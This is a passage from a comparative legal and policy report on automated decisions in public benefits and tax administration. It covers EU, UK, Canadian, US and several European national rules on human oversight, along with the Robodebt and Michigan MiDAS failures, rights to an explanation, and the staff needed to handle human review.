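Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems will affect fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must describe how and how often the agency will use the system, whom it could harm, how humans will oversee it, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong. The agency must update the assessment when any of these details change. If this rule had applied to HMRC and its matching had been high-risk AI, HMRC would have found it hard to treat dropping the payroll check as an internal matter. The 2026 amendment lets agencies reuse parts of the data protection assessment that the GDPR already requires. This saves work, but an agency that mainly copies old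 text could miss problems with the new system.

None of these articles requires an official to approve every decision. Under Article 14, the oversight required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context, so one team might monitor thousands of automated decisions if a national law permits the automation. A benefits agency that uses AI has to satisfy both the AI Act, which regulates how well people can oversee a system, and Article 22 of the GDPR, which determines when a decision needs a person.

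The 2026 amendment also weakened the Act's separate duty on staff knowledge. Organisations must now take measures to support "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent, so this change should matter more for officials who use a general chatbot than for those who oversee a benefits model.

### When the AI Act's rules start to apply

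The rules for these systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Benefits system | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| New type, first in use on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Already in use before then, and its design changes significantly on or after that date | From the change |
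| Already in use before then, with no significant change in design | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The date depends on when the first unit of a type came into use, not on when an agency bought its own. A city could install an unchanged 2027 product in 2028 and still have until August 2030 to comply. This gives agencies and vendors a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid changing the design. It might also discourage improvements to human oversight, if a vendor fears that a redesigned review process would count as a significant change.

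### The United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, an organisation has to consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling.

For most data, the Act lifts the old prohibition on significant automated decisions but requires safeguards. The agency must inform the person, let them make representations, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, such as health records, where the agency generally needs explicit consent or a law that meets a substantial public interest. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, so the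 definition could change without a new Act.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, described what it expects of reviewers in guidance written under the old law, which it has been revising for the new Act. Reviewers should actively check a recommendation and not apply it routinely. They should look at all the available input data, take other factors into account, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. HMRC's temporary staff would have struggled to meet this standard in 2025 because they worked without the payroll evidence.

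If the suspensions counted as solely automated, HMRC would owe claimants the four safeguards, but the new articles do not require an agency to provide human intervention before it acts. A family could therefore have the right to human intervention and still go weeks without the benefit. The American matching law discussed earlier is stronger on this point because it regulates what an agency must do before it acts.

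### Canada

Canada's federal government adjusts the human role in a decision to the stakes. The Treasury Board first issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive covers systems that assist officials or replace them, including software with fixed rules. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publishes the result.

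| Impact level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Reversible and brief | The system may |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person must |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person must |

This is easier to apply than "solely" or "draws strongly", since the department knows the answer before the first case arrives. But the department answers the questions about itself, and it gets a 15% deduction if it earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk. A system with a raw score of 55% would fall from level III to level II and no longer need a person to make the final decision. The precautions may well justify the lower level, provided they work as the department described.

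Each level applies to a whole system, although the same system can affect people very differently. An agency can easily restart a small monthly payment, but that does not undo the harm to someone who lost a home in the meantime. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, but this rule does not ensure that the person checks the machine's work well. The directive also requires testing, training and outside review, and these requirements become stricter at higher levels.

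### The US federal government and New York

The US federal government has no general equivalent of Article 22. Under the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, or on their access to important government services. As in the AI Act, a system can belong to this category whether or not a person oversees it. The "principal basis" test also resembles the SCHUFA test, because both depend on how much weight the output carries.

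Agencies must test a high-impact system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must provide human oversight and intervention suited to the use, and people affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use if, for example, it would unacceptably impede critical operations. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, so a new administration can withdraw it as easily as this one replaced its predecessor's. The matching law is a statute and still applies alongside it.

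New York State briefly had a much stricter rule on paper. The LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, barred state agencies from using automated decision-making for public assistance, or where it would materially affect someone's rights or welfare, unless a law authorised it and people continued to review its operation meaningfully. Agencies would also have had to assess each system every two years and stop using any that produced discriminatory results. In February 2025 an amendment largely replaced these provisions with disclosure requirements, so descriptions of the 2024 act as a guarantee of human review are out of date. Agencies must now publish the automated tools they use in employment decisions, and the state's technology office keeps an inventory of AI systems.

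### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Required human role | Remedy for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effect | Meaningful involvement before the decision, unless an exception applies | Human intervention, a chance to give views, and a right to contest |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | AI used to decide on or evaluate eligibility for public benefits, unless exempt; always if it profiles people | Competent overseers who can override or stop the system; no approval of each decision | Notice that the agency uses the system; a complaint to the supervisory authority |
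| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Usually none beforehand; stricter for sensitive data | Information, representations, human intervention, and a right to contest |
| Canada's directive | Impact level III or IV | A person makes the final decision | Information about how to challenge the decision |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output as a principal basis for a decision with significant effect | Trained operators, with oversight and intervention suited to the use | Timely human review and appeal, where appropriate |
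| New York, as passed in 2024 | Automated decision-making in public assistance or with a material effect on rights or welfare | Continued meaningful review, plus a law that authorises the use | The agency must stop using a system found to discriminate |
| New York, as amended in 2025 | Automated tools for employment decisions; AI systems in the state inventory | No general requirement | Public disclosure only |

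## Decisions that no official takes

Article 22 of the GDPR lets a national law authorise decisions that no official takes, as long as people can get human intervention afterwards. Germany has had such a law for taxes since January 2017, so its tax offices can issue assessments that nobody has read.

### A German tax return from start to finish

An employee in Cologne has one job and a private pension. Under section 93c of the tax code, the companies and insurers that hold data about her generally have to send it to the tax authority by the end of February. They include her tax number, so there is little risk that the authority links the data to someone else. She files her return online and adds what they cannot know, such as how far she commutes. If she leaves their figures unchanged, the figures count as her own statements under section 150(7).

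A program works out the tax from fixed rules, and a risk filter screens the return for anything an official should check. Section 88(5) requires the filter to send officials a sufficient random sample of returns as well as the risky ones. Officials must also be able to pick out returns themselves, and the authority must regularly review how well the filter works. The authority must not publish details of the filter if this could endanger equal and lawful taxation, so taxpayers don't know what triggers a check.

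The employee can also take her return out of the automatic process by filling in a field on the form for anything she thinks an official should consider. Under section 155(4), which the legal publisher Haufe reproduces, this is a reason for an official to handle the case. It is an unusually simple way to reach a person before a decision, but it helps only people who know that their case is out of the ordinary. If her employer reported a bonus she never received and she does not notice, she will leave the field empty. Unless the risk filter flags the bonus, only the random sample is likely to bring her return to an official.

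If nothing diverts the tax return to an official, the tax office issues the assessment without anyone there having looked at it. German law treats an official decision as an expression of the agency's will, so section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code provides that the agency is deemed to have decided once the machine has finished processing. The employee who filed the return then has a month to object, and if she does, the tax office has to examine the whole case again.

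The government's main argument for this arrangement was capacity. In its 2016 bill, it warned the Bundestag, the German parliament, that without reform the tax administration might become unable to carry out its legal duties as the constitution requires. An official who has to glance at every return has less time for the ones that need careful review.

### Rules in seven countries

Other German agencies cannot fully automate a decision just because there is no reason to involve an official. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows full automation only if a legal provision permits it and the agency has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment is leeway to judge whether someone meets a vague condition, such as being reliable. Social benefits are an exception, with their own provision that is closer to the tax rule. It also requires the agency to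 consider relevant facts that a claimant reports and the automatic process would miss.

| Country | When software may decide alone | Limits on the type of software | How a person can get involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, general rule | A law permits it and there is no discretion or margin of assessment | None stated | An objection, where the law provides for one, or a court case |
| Finland | No part of the case needs individual consideration, or an official has already done that part | Only rules that people set in advance | A request for review, which software may rarely decide |
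| Sweden | No general restriction | None stated | An ordinary appeal |
| Hungary | No discretion, all data available, nobody with opposing interests | Varies by sector | A request for the full procedure within five days, where there is no appeal |
| France | A law permits it and the agency can explain the result | No sole reliance on algorithms that revise their own rules without human control | A review that does not rely solely on the algorithm |
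| Italy | Software may not be the only basis for a decision | AI may only support a decision | Someone must be able to confirm or reject the result |
| Austria, 2026 bill | A regulation lists the type of case, which must be "suitable" | The agency must be able to trace how the system works | An objection within two weeks, which cancels the decision |

Finland's rules, in force since 2023, are among the strictest. Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025), in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*, trace them to criticism from the Parliamentary Ombudsman and a parliamentary committee, which found that automation had left gaps in legal remedies and in officials' liability. A model that learns from data may help prepare a Finnish case but may not decide it. Agencies must test and monitor their systems, document the rules clearly enough to prove them lawful, and record who is responsible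 for each task. An official can do the part that needs judgement and leave the rest to software, for example by accepting a student's reason for interrupting a course and letting a program calculate the grant.

Sweden took the opposite course from Finland. Its Administrative Procedure Act of 2017 simply lists automated decisions alongside those taken by one official or by several. Swedish agencies must still be objective and give reasons, so the two countries may differ less in practice than in law. But the Swedish agency largely decides for itself which cases are simple enough to automate.

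In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law that widened the use of automated decisions. It held that an agency may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. The agency must also be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled the case. A machine-learning model that an agency trains once, approves and then leaves unchanged does not revise its own rules, so people go too far when they describe the ruling, as they sometimes do, as a ban on machine learning. The duty to explain is probably the greater obstacle for such a model, especially if it is complex.

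The Italian cases began with a program that assigned teachers to schools. Some teachers had to move far from home while colleagues with lower rankings got the posts they had wanted, and the education ministry could not give a satisfactory explanation. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that people must be able to find out how such a program works and that judges must be able to review it. In December it added that the program must not discriminate, and that a person must be able to check, confirm or reject its result. Unlike the German legislature, the court saw no reason in principle to keep software out of discretionary decisions.

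Italy's Law 132/2025 has since set rules for AI specifically. Ferrari Zumbini explains in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* that the law requires public authorities to use AI to work faster and improve services, and to keep that use traceable. Article 14 confines AI to a supporting role and leaves a person solely responsible for the decision.

Germany has changed less. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), a committee's revision of a government bill, rewrites the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on electronic communication but leaves section 35a unchanged. The *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda* could matter more to people who receive automated decisions. In it, the federal and state governments agreed that from the end of 2027 people should have to object to the agency before going to court only if a law expressly says so. The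 change is meant to save time, but after an automated decision, an official often first reads the file when the person objects, and it is much harder to get an official to read it through a lawsuit.

### Austria's new test of suitability

Until now, a person has had to approve every written decision under Austria's general procedure law. On 23 September 2026 the lower house of parliament voted to change this (APA-OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026). The upper house still had to agree, which observers regarded as a formality (Cornelißen, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, 2026). The responsible state secretary, Alexander Pröll, gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples of what agencies might automate.

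The text of the Austrian government's bill, *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*, does not mention discretion as a limit on full automation. It allows full automation only for types of case that are suitable given their facts, their legal questions and the state of the art. Agencies could therefore automate more as AI improves, without a new law. Before using a system, an authority must test it and document the tests. It must also monitor the results, be able to intervene, and state on each decision that software made it.

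The digital-rights group epicenter.works accepts full automation for clearly defined, low-risk cases that follow fixed rules. It objects that the bill distinguishes too little between rule-based software and language models. The requirement to trace how a system works might exclude many language models in practice, but this depends largely on what counts as "sufficient" traceability, which the bill leaves open.

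Austria gives people a strong remedy, however. An objection cancels the decision, and the agency may not use full automation for the new one. Someone who gets an incorrect fee notice can stop it within two weeks without proving anything. But the same rule could work badly for a family that thinks its award is too low, because on the bill's wording, objecting would seem to cancel the whole award until an official makes a new one.

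### Applying a rule and weighing circumstances

Most of these countries distinguish between applying fixed criteria, such as a child's age or the number of days someone worked, and weighing the circumstances of a case. Deciding whether repaying a debt would cause undue hardship requires such weighing.

Many legal terms fall in between. Galetta and Hofmann argue in *Evolving AI-based automation* (2023) that it is almost impossible to draw a clear line, because so much of the law's language is open to some degree. They would instead ask how far a system helps an agency perform better. Finnish researchers cited by Mäntylä and colleagues make the related point that deciding which cases need no individual consideration is itself a judgement that someone has to make.

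A German tax office may charge a taxpayer for filing a return late, but not if the taxpayer credibly shows that the delay was excusable. An official has to judge, for example, whether an illness or a death in the family was serious enough. But under section 152(2) of the tax code, the charge is generally compulsory if the return is filed more than 14 months after the end of the tax year, unless, for example, no tax is due. The usual rate for an annual return is 0.25% of the tax still owed for each month of delay, with a minimum of €25 a month.

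Suppose a woman's 2024 tax return was due on 31 July 2025. She spent most of the following months in hospital and filed on 20 May 2026, owing €1,000. The return was in its tenth month of delay, so the late-filing charge is €250. A computer can calculate this because parliament changed the law so that the charge no longer depends on whether she had a good excuse.

Her stay in hospital may still help her, because the tax office can extend a deadline retroactively or waive a charge that would be unfair in her case. But she has to ask, and an official has to consider her reasons. The law has moved this judgement to a separate procedure that people may not know about, so the computer that sends the €250 bill exercises no discretion.

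Alternatively, the rule can keep the excuse and list what counts, such as at least four weeks in hospital. The software could then accept anyone with a matching hospital record. But another taxpayer may have missed the deadline because a violent partner hid her post. The agency can add that reason once it hears of such a case, but there will always be a first person whose reason is missing. Software can safely use the list to accept excuses if it sends all other cases to an official, but it is unfair for the software to refuse everyone whose reason is not listed.

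A current language model could read the second woman's letter and would probably see why her case deserves sympathy, so lack of ability is a weaker objection to automating such judgements than it was when Germany passed section 35a. But reasonable people disagree about how long a family crisis excuses a delay, so an agency can't just test the model against correct answers. Someone has to choose how strict to be and be able to defend that choice. An official can choose in each case, or a minister can choose in advance for everyone, but choosing in advance works well only if the cases are alike.

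Ferrari Zumbini proposes classifying decisions as human, automated or hybrid instead of discretionary or non-discretionary. This describes practice better, since many decisions are partly automated. But the new categories are based on how an agency made a decision, so a legislature cannot use them to determine what an agency should be allowed to automate. The older distinction still helps with that, provided the agency publishes how it has turned vague terms into fixed ones.

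### Robodebt

Fixed criteria are not enough to make an automated decision safe. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a simple rule that required no discretion, but the rule did not match the law.

People on Australian benefits had to report what they earned each fortnight. Since the 1990s, the welfare agency had compared these reports with tax records, which usually gave one total for a whole year or period of employment. If the two disagreed, staff investigated, and could ask the employer for payslips to work out what the person had earned in each fortnight. They completed about 20,000 investigations a year.

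The Department of Human Services began to replace this process in 2015 and introduced an online system on a large scale in September 2016. The department now wrote to people asking them to explain the difference. If they did not reply, or only confirmed the tax office's total, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt. Staff no longer routinely obtained payslips first, and in many cases no official examined the debt. At its peak the system produced about 20,000 letters a week.

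Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. By law, the government needed evidence of a debt, but people had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips that were several years old or from employers that had since closed. Many never received the first letter because it went to an old address. The department often added a 10% recovery fee, passed debts to private collectors and took money from tax refunds.

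#### How averaging creates a false debt

In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight. A claimant can earn up to A$150 a fortnight and keep the full benefit, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. Someone works for the first 13 fortnights of the year, earns A$2,000 in each and claims nothing. The job then ends, and for the other 13 fortnights the person has no income, reports this correctly and receives the full benefit.

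The tax office holds only the total for the year, A$26,000. Spread over 26 fortnights, this comes to A$1,000 each.

| Each fortnight without work | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings above the free amount | A$0 | A$850 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$425 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$175 |

The person correctly received 13 × A$600 = A$7,800. The software calculates that only 13 × A$175 = A$2,275 was due and bills the person for the difference, A$5,525. With the 10% fee, the total is A$6,077.50, although the person owes nothing.

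Averaging would have given the right answer if the person had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It does the most harm to people with irregular work, who are also especially likely to need a benefit for part of the year. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. If someone on the benefit all year earns A$300 in half of the fortnights and nothing in the rest, the average is A$150, which is within the free amount. The software therefore calculates no reduction, although the benefit should have been A$75 lower in each of the 13 fortnights with earnings.

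#### The courts, the Royal Commission and the money

In November 2019, a few days after it stopped relying on averaging alone, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for a debt it had calculated this way. The case concerned Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken. In 2020 the government promised to repay the money it had collected on such debts and agreed to pay a further A$112 million to settle a class action. When the court approved that settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

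In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way would require a change in the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet did not mention this. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts. The scheme was supposed to save billions, but by the Commission's account it cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

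In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval, after the inquiry uncovered new evidence.

The Commission recommended a general law on automated decisions. Agencies would have to tell people when they use automation, explain in plain language how it works, give them a clear way to seek review and let independent experts examine the rules. The government accepted the idea in November 2023 and held a consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. It had not passed a general law when it agreed to the second settlement.

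Independent experts could have spotted the averaging rule in minutes, so publication might have helped a lot. Better data has since made averaging less tempting. Since December 2020, Australia has counted wages when an employer pays them, and the welfare agency can use the employer's report of each payment. This gives the program a figure for the right period, which a person checking an annual total would also have lacked.

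### Michigan's fraud findings

From 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to make decisions harder to automate than Robodebt's. It compared claims with wage records, and sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. Claimants who did not answer within about ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times their value, and could take money from wages and tax refunds.

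Fraud requires intent, which neither a wage record nor an unread message shows. The state later reviewed about 40,000 fraud findings that the system had made by itself and found 85% of them wrong. Of about 22,600 findings with some human involvement, 44% were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed, so comparing these rates does not measure the effect of staff involvement, but the error rate was high even with staff involved. The agency stopped making fraud findings without staff involvement in 2015, and the state later agreed to a US$20 million settlement.

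Robodebt went wrong over a fact that software could have used correctly with the right data. In Michigan, better wage records would have removed some of the false alarms but would not have shown intent. Before it allows full automation, a legislature therefore needs to ask whether the decision depends only on fixed criteria and whether the agency's data prove that a person meets them.

### What full automation does well

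Both scandals concerned people whom the state accused of owing money. Most automated decisions are more routine. In Norway, according to research that Galetta and Hofmann cite, software makes most tax decisions about individuals, most housing benefit decisions and over 70% of student loan decisions.

Speed is the most obvious advantage. Mäntylä and colleagues report that Hungarian law allows an agency 24 hours for an automatic decision, eight days for a simple case that an official decides, and 60 days for a full procedure. These are legal limits and the cases differ, so automation itself saves less time than the figures suggest. Still, someone who needs a certificate to start a job benefits from getting it the next day.

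Fixed rules also treat like cases alike. Two families with the same income and the same number of children get the same amount, whichever office handles their claims and however tired its staff are. This is an advantage only if the rule is right. Robodebt also treated people equally, but its rule was wrong. Still, it's much easier to correct one wrong rule for everyone than to find the errors of several hundred officials.

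The strongest argument concerns people who never apply for a benefit because they do not know about it, find the form too difficult or are ashamed to ask. The explanatory notes to the Austrian bill, published by the Austrian Parliament, mention two existing schemes that need no application. One is the family allowance, and the other is a tax assessment through which the tax office refunds tax to employees who have not filed a return.

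The bill would provide a general basis for such "no-stop" procedures, in which the agency already knows all the relevant facts. Germany has similar plans for child benefit. The federal and state governments promised to simplify claims by January 2027 and to consider doing without applications, and the digital ministry, BMDS, announces payment without an application in an information paper.

Officials could also pay these benefits by opening every file, but that would take far more staff. The people who gain would otherwise have had no contact with an official, so automation does not deprive them of that contact.

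Automatic payment works only for families whose details are in the registers. Parents whose child was born abroad may still have to apply, and this may be harder if most other families no longer need the form and the agency has cut the staff who helped with it. The amount of money automation saves is also uncertain. The Austrian government's assessment of its bill, published by Parliament, gives no estimate for automated decisions because nobody yet knows how many agencies will use them.

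### Should awards be easier to automate than refusals?

People who receive exactly what they asked for have little reason to want an official to review their case. A wrong refusal can leave a family without rent money, while a wrong award mostly costs the state. It therefore seems sensible to let software approve claims more readily than it refuses them. The Austrian tax refunds follow this approach because they are meant for people who are owed money.

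Article 22 does not distinguish between favourable and unfavourable decisions, and neither do the German rules. A decision that looks favourable may not be. An award of €300 to someone entitled to €500 is partly a refusal, and the person may not notice. A building permit helps the owner but may harm a neighbour. For this reason, Hungary excludes automatic decisions where someone has opposing interests, and Austria's no-stop procedure covers only cases with a single party.

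A mistaken award can also turn into a debt, and so into an adverse action. A family that receives €100 a month too much for three years may later face a demand for €3,600 that it has already spent on food and rent. An agency that approves claims automatically saves staff and decides faster, so it should bear the cost of its own errors unless the claimant gave false information or could easily have seen that the amount was wrong.

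With that protection, the case for treating awards differently is strong wherever the law requires judgement. Software could accept a late return from someone with a hospital record, while an official reads the letter from a woman whose partner hid her post. The agency would excuse a few people who did not deserve it, and could check a random sample to estimate how many. Officials would also need to see some of the accepted cases, because if they read only those the software could not approve, they may come to expect a bad excuse in every letter.

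Whether an official or software takes a decision matters less when the law leaves no room for judgement. If a benefit ends at 18 and a reliable register shows that a child has turned 18, an official could only confirm the date. Software can stop that payment, provided it gives notice first and someone can correct a wrong date of birth. It should not stop a payment because a parent failed to answer a letter, or because the family appears from the data to have moved abroad. HMRC's Child Benefit checks led to wrongful suspensions for many families on these grounds, even though staff made each suspension.

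## Challenging a decision and finding who is responsible

Someone who receives a wrong decision may need one agency to correct the decision and another to correct the record that led to it. Anna, the claimant in the earlier income example, has a training grant of €600 a month after losing her job, and a benefit tops up her income to €1,500. Suppose that this time the benefits agency uses the right figures and pays her €900 a month. Then her former employer mistakenly reports that it paid her €1,800 in September. The tax authority records this figure and passes it on. The benefits agency's software calculates that Anna was entitled to nothing that month and sends her a demand for €900. A housing agency has also obtained the €1,800 figure.

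### From the first letter to the last copy

| Step | Who must act | Where the process can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Benefits agency | The letter goes to an old address, or Anna takes it for a scam |
| Reasons | Benefits agency | The letter gives a total but not the payment or the month |
| Evidence | Benefits agency, with the tax authority and the employer | Each of them refers Anna to another |
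| Human review | Benefits agency | The reviewer checks only the calculation, which is correct |
| Repayment | Benefits agency | The debt department goes on collecting after Anna has won |
| Correction at the source | Employer and tax authority | The employer has closed or does not reply |
| Correction of copies | Tax authority and every agency that received the figure | Nobody knows who has it, or an agency corrects the figure but not its decision |

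If the letter named the employer, the amount and the month, Anna would see the mistake at once. Ferrari Zumbini compares how different legal systems would treat a website that refuses someone a bonus and tells them only that they are not entitled to it. Nearly all of them would consider the refusal unlawful, but they differ on whether the agency can fix it by giving reasons later. English law, and to some extent American law, lets an agency add reasons during a lawsuit, while an Italian court would still annul the decision. Reasons given that late are of little use to Anna, who needs them to decide whether to object.

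She also has to prove that she did not receive the payment. A bank statement helps, but she might have a second account. The benefits agency has only the data the tax authority sent, which came from the employer, so each agency has a reason to send her elsewhere. The simplest remedy is to require the benefits agency to make the inquiries, because it already has a connection to the tax authority and an employer is more likely to answer an agency than a former employee.

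Under the GDPR, Anna can require the tax authority to correct a wrong figure. She can also ask an agency to stop using a figure while it checks its accuracy, though there are exceptions, including one for important public interests. After the correction, the tax authority must inform every recipient of the figure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If Anna asks, it must tell her who the recipients are. But these duties cover only the data, and housing law determines whether the housing agency must reopen its decision. Anna may therefore have to object there as well, perhaps after the deadline.

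According to Ferrari Zumbini, Estonian law forbids agencies from storing the same information in several databases, so once the source is corrected, all later queries return the corrected data. The correction does not change decisions that agencies have already made, but X-Road's logs can help to find those decisions because they show which agencies asked for Anna's income before the correction. The tax authority could then ask each of those agencies to look at her case again. This is much harder if the tax authority has sent out copies of whole files, since it may not know whose records the recipients used.

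### What an explanation has to contain

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on how much an organisation has to explain about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too weak. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires. The court that had to enforce this finding then asked the EU Court what the company had to tell her.

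According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that the company must also explain any difference between the result it calculated and the one it gave the customer.

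A company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. An agency that buys a model therefore needs a contract that lets it hand over the documentation.

The agency could simply tell Anna that it counted €1,800 from her former employer as September income, and that without that payment she would owe nothing. A risk score is harder to explain in this way because many changes to the data might have lowered it, and the agency has to choose which ones to mention.

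The right in the Austrian case applies to decisions without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that do have it. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person can ask for an explanation if an organisation based a decision on the output of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses entitlement to benefits, even if an official made the final decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that this right matters only where the GDPR does not already give the person an explanation.

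It is unclear how much effect Article 86 will have before December 2027. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the amendment that delayed the high-risk rules did not delay Article 86. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules that classify systems as high-risk among those delayed until 2 December 2027. Until then, an agency could argue that none of its systems counts as high-risk.

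French law gives people more detail. An agency must state in its decision that it used an algorithm, or the decision is void. On request, the agency must explain how far the algorithm contributed, which data it processed and where they came from, what parameters and weights it applied to the person's situation, and what operations it carried out. The origin of the data is the most useful of these to Anna.

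To answer such a request a year later, an agency needs to have kept:

- every piece of data it used, with the source and the date it obtained it
- the version of the rule or model in use that day
- the output, and what the official saw and did before approving it
- a means of running the case again with one fact changed

After correcting the wrong figure, the agency must also keep the original, marked as wrong. If it overwrites the €1,800, it can no longer show why it demanded the money. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short where an agency can reclaim payments from several years ago.

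### Human review takes staff

Someone who objects also needs an official's time, and software can send notices much faster than an agency can hire people to deal with the replies. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) studies a similar shortage at Missouri's food assistance call centres.

Applicants for SNAP food assistance must complete an interview within 30 days, and in Missouri they have to phone for it. Some of them sued in *Holmes v. Knodell*, including one who had called ten times in three days. Nearly half of all refusals were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview, not because the applicant was ineligible. The judge ruled that the state had violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. As far as Daw and colleagues know, no court had previously found that an operational system such as a call centre violated due process.

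The researchers used daily reports from the court files, which covered four call centres from September 2021 to December 2023. On average, callers gave up on 54.5% of calls. Federal guidance for such centres refers to a staffing formula called Erlang-A, which assumes that callers who hang up never call again. People who need help to buy food usually do call again, so the assumption fits these centres less well than it may fit a shop.

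In the researchers' model, a caller who hangs up may redial within hours, redial after some days, or give up for good. A caller who gets through may have to call again with more documents. People who receive the benefit return for another interview every six months. When a centre is overloaded, the model settles into a state in which:

people who give up for good each day = *a* − *n* × *s* × *r*

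Here *a* is the number of new applicants a day, *n* the number of staff, *s* the number of successful interviews each staff member completes a day, and *r* the share of people on the benefit who leave it before their next interview. The formula does not include callers' patience, because more persistent callers do not lead to more interviews. If callers are more persistent, the queue grows until just as many give up.

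The researchers then calculated how many staff each centre would need to bring the average wait below a minute:

| Call centre | Actual staff | Needed according to Erlang-A | Needed if people call back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5 | 13 | 52 |
| 2 | 52 | 125 | 194 |
| 3 | 72 | 203 | 217 |
| 4 | 51 | 58 | 58 |

The study's main result is that the standard formula can leave a centre with up to 84% too few staff. That figure comes from the first centre and uses a different target, fewer than 10% of calls abandoned. It is weak evidence because the model assumes an overloaded centre, and this one hardly seems to have been overloaded. It received only 228 calls a day of about 21 minutes each, which is full-time work for about nine people. The second and third centres were badly congested, and the formula falls short by 36% and 7% there. By either method, both had less than half the staff they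 needed.

The court files did not show who had called back, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions. The size of the shortfall is therefore uncertain, but callbacks clearly add to the work. The state had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to get waits below two minutes. In the model, 50 would be enough if interviews took half as long. That would help applicants only if the shorter interviews were still accurate.

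#### A burst of notices

Suppose a benefits agency has a review team with 400 working hours a week. Ordinary objections take up 300 of them, and each review takes an hour. The agency introduces a new data match and sends 6,000 notices in one week. If 30% of the recipients object, the team has 1,800 extra reviews and 100 spare hours a week, so it seems to need 18 weeks to clear them.

But people who are waiting will phone to ask about their case. If a fifth of them phone each week and each call takes 15 minutes, the calls take 90 hours in the first week. The team then completes only 10 of the extra reviews. For a backlog of *B* reviews:

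backlog a week later = *B* − (100 − 0.05 × *B*)

Clearing the backlog now takes about 47 weeks. If the backlog had started above 2,000, the calls would have taken more than the spare time, and it would have grown until people gave up or the agency found more staff.

Three more reviewers would roughly double the spare hours and clear the 1,800 cases in about 12 weeks. Alternatively, the agency could send 300 notices a week for 20 weeks, which would produce 90 objections a week, and the existing team could review them as they came in. An agency should therefore base the number of notices it sends each week on how many objections its staff can handle, even if the software could send them all overnight.

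### Who answers for what

Anna's €900 debt began with an employer's typing error, but several organisations could have stopped it. It helps to separate responsibility for the data, the rule or model, the individual decision, and the decision to use the system.

| What went wrong | Who answers for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
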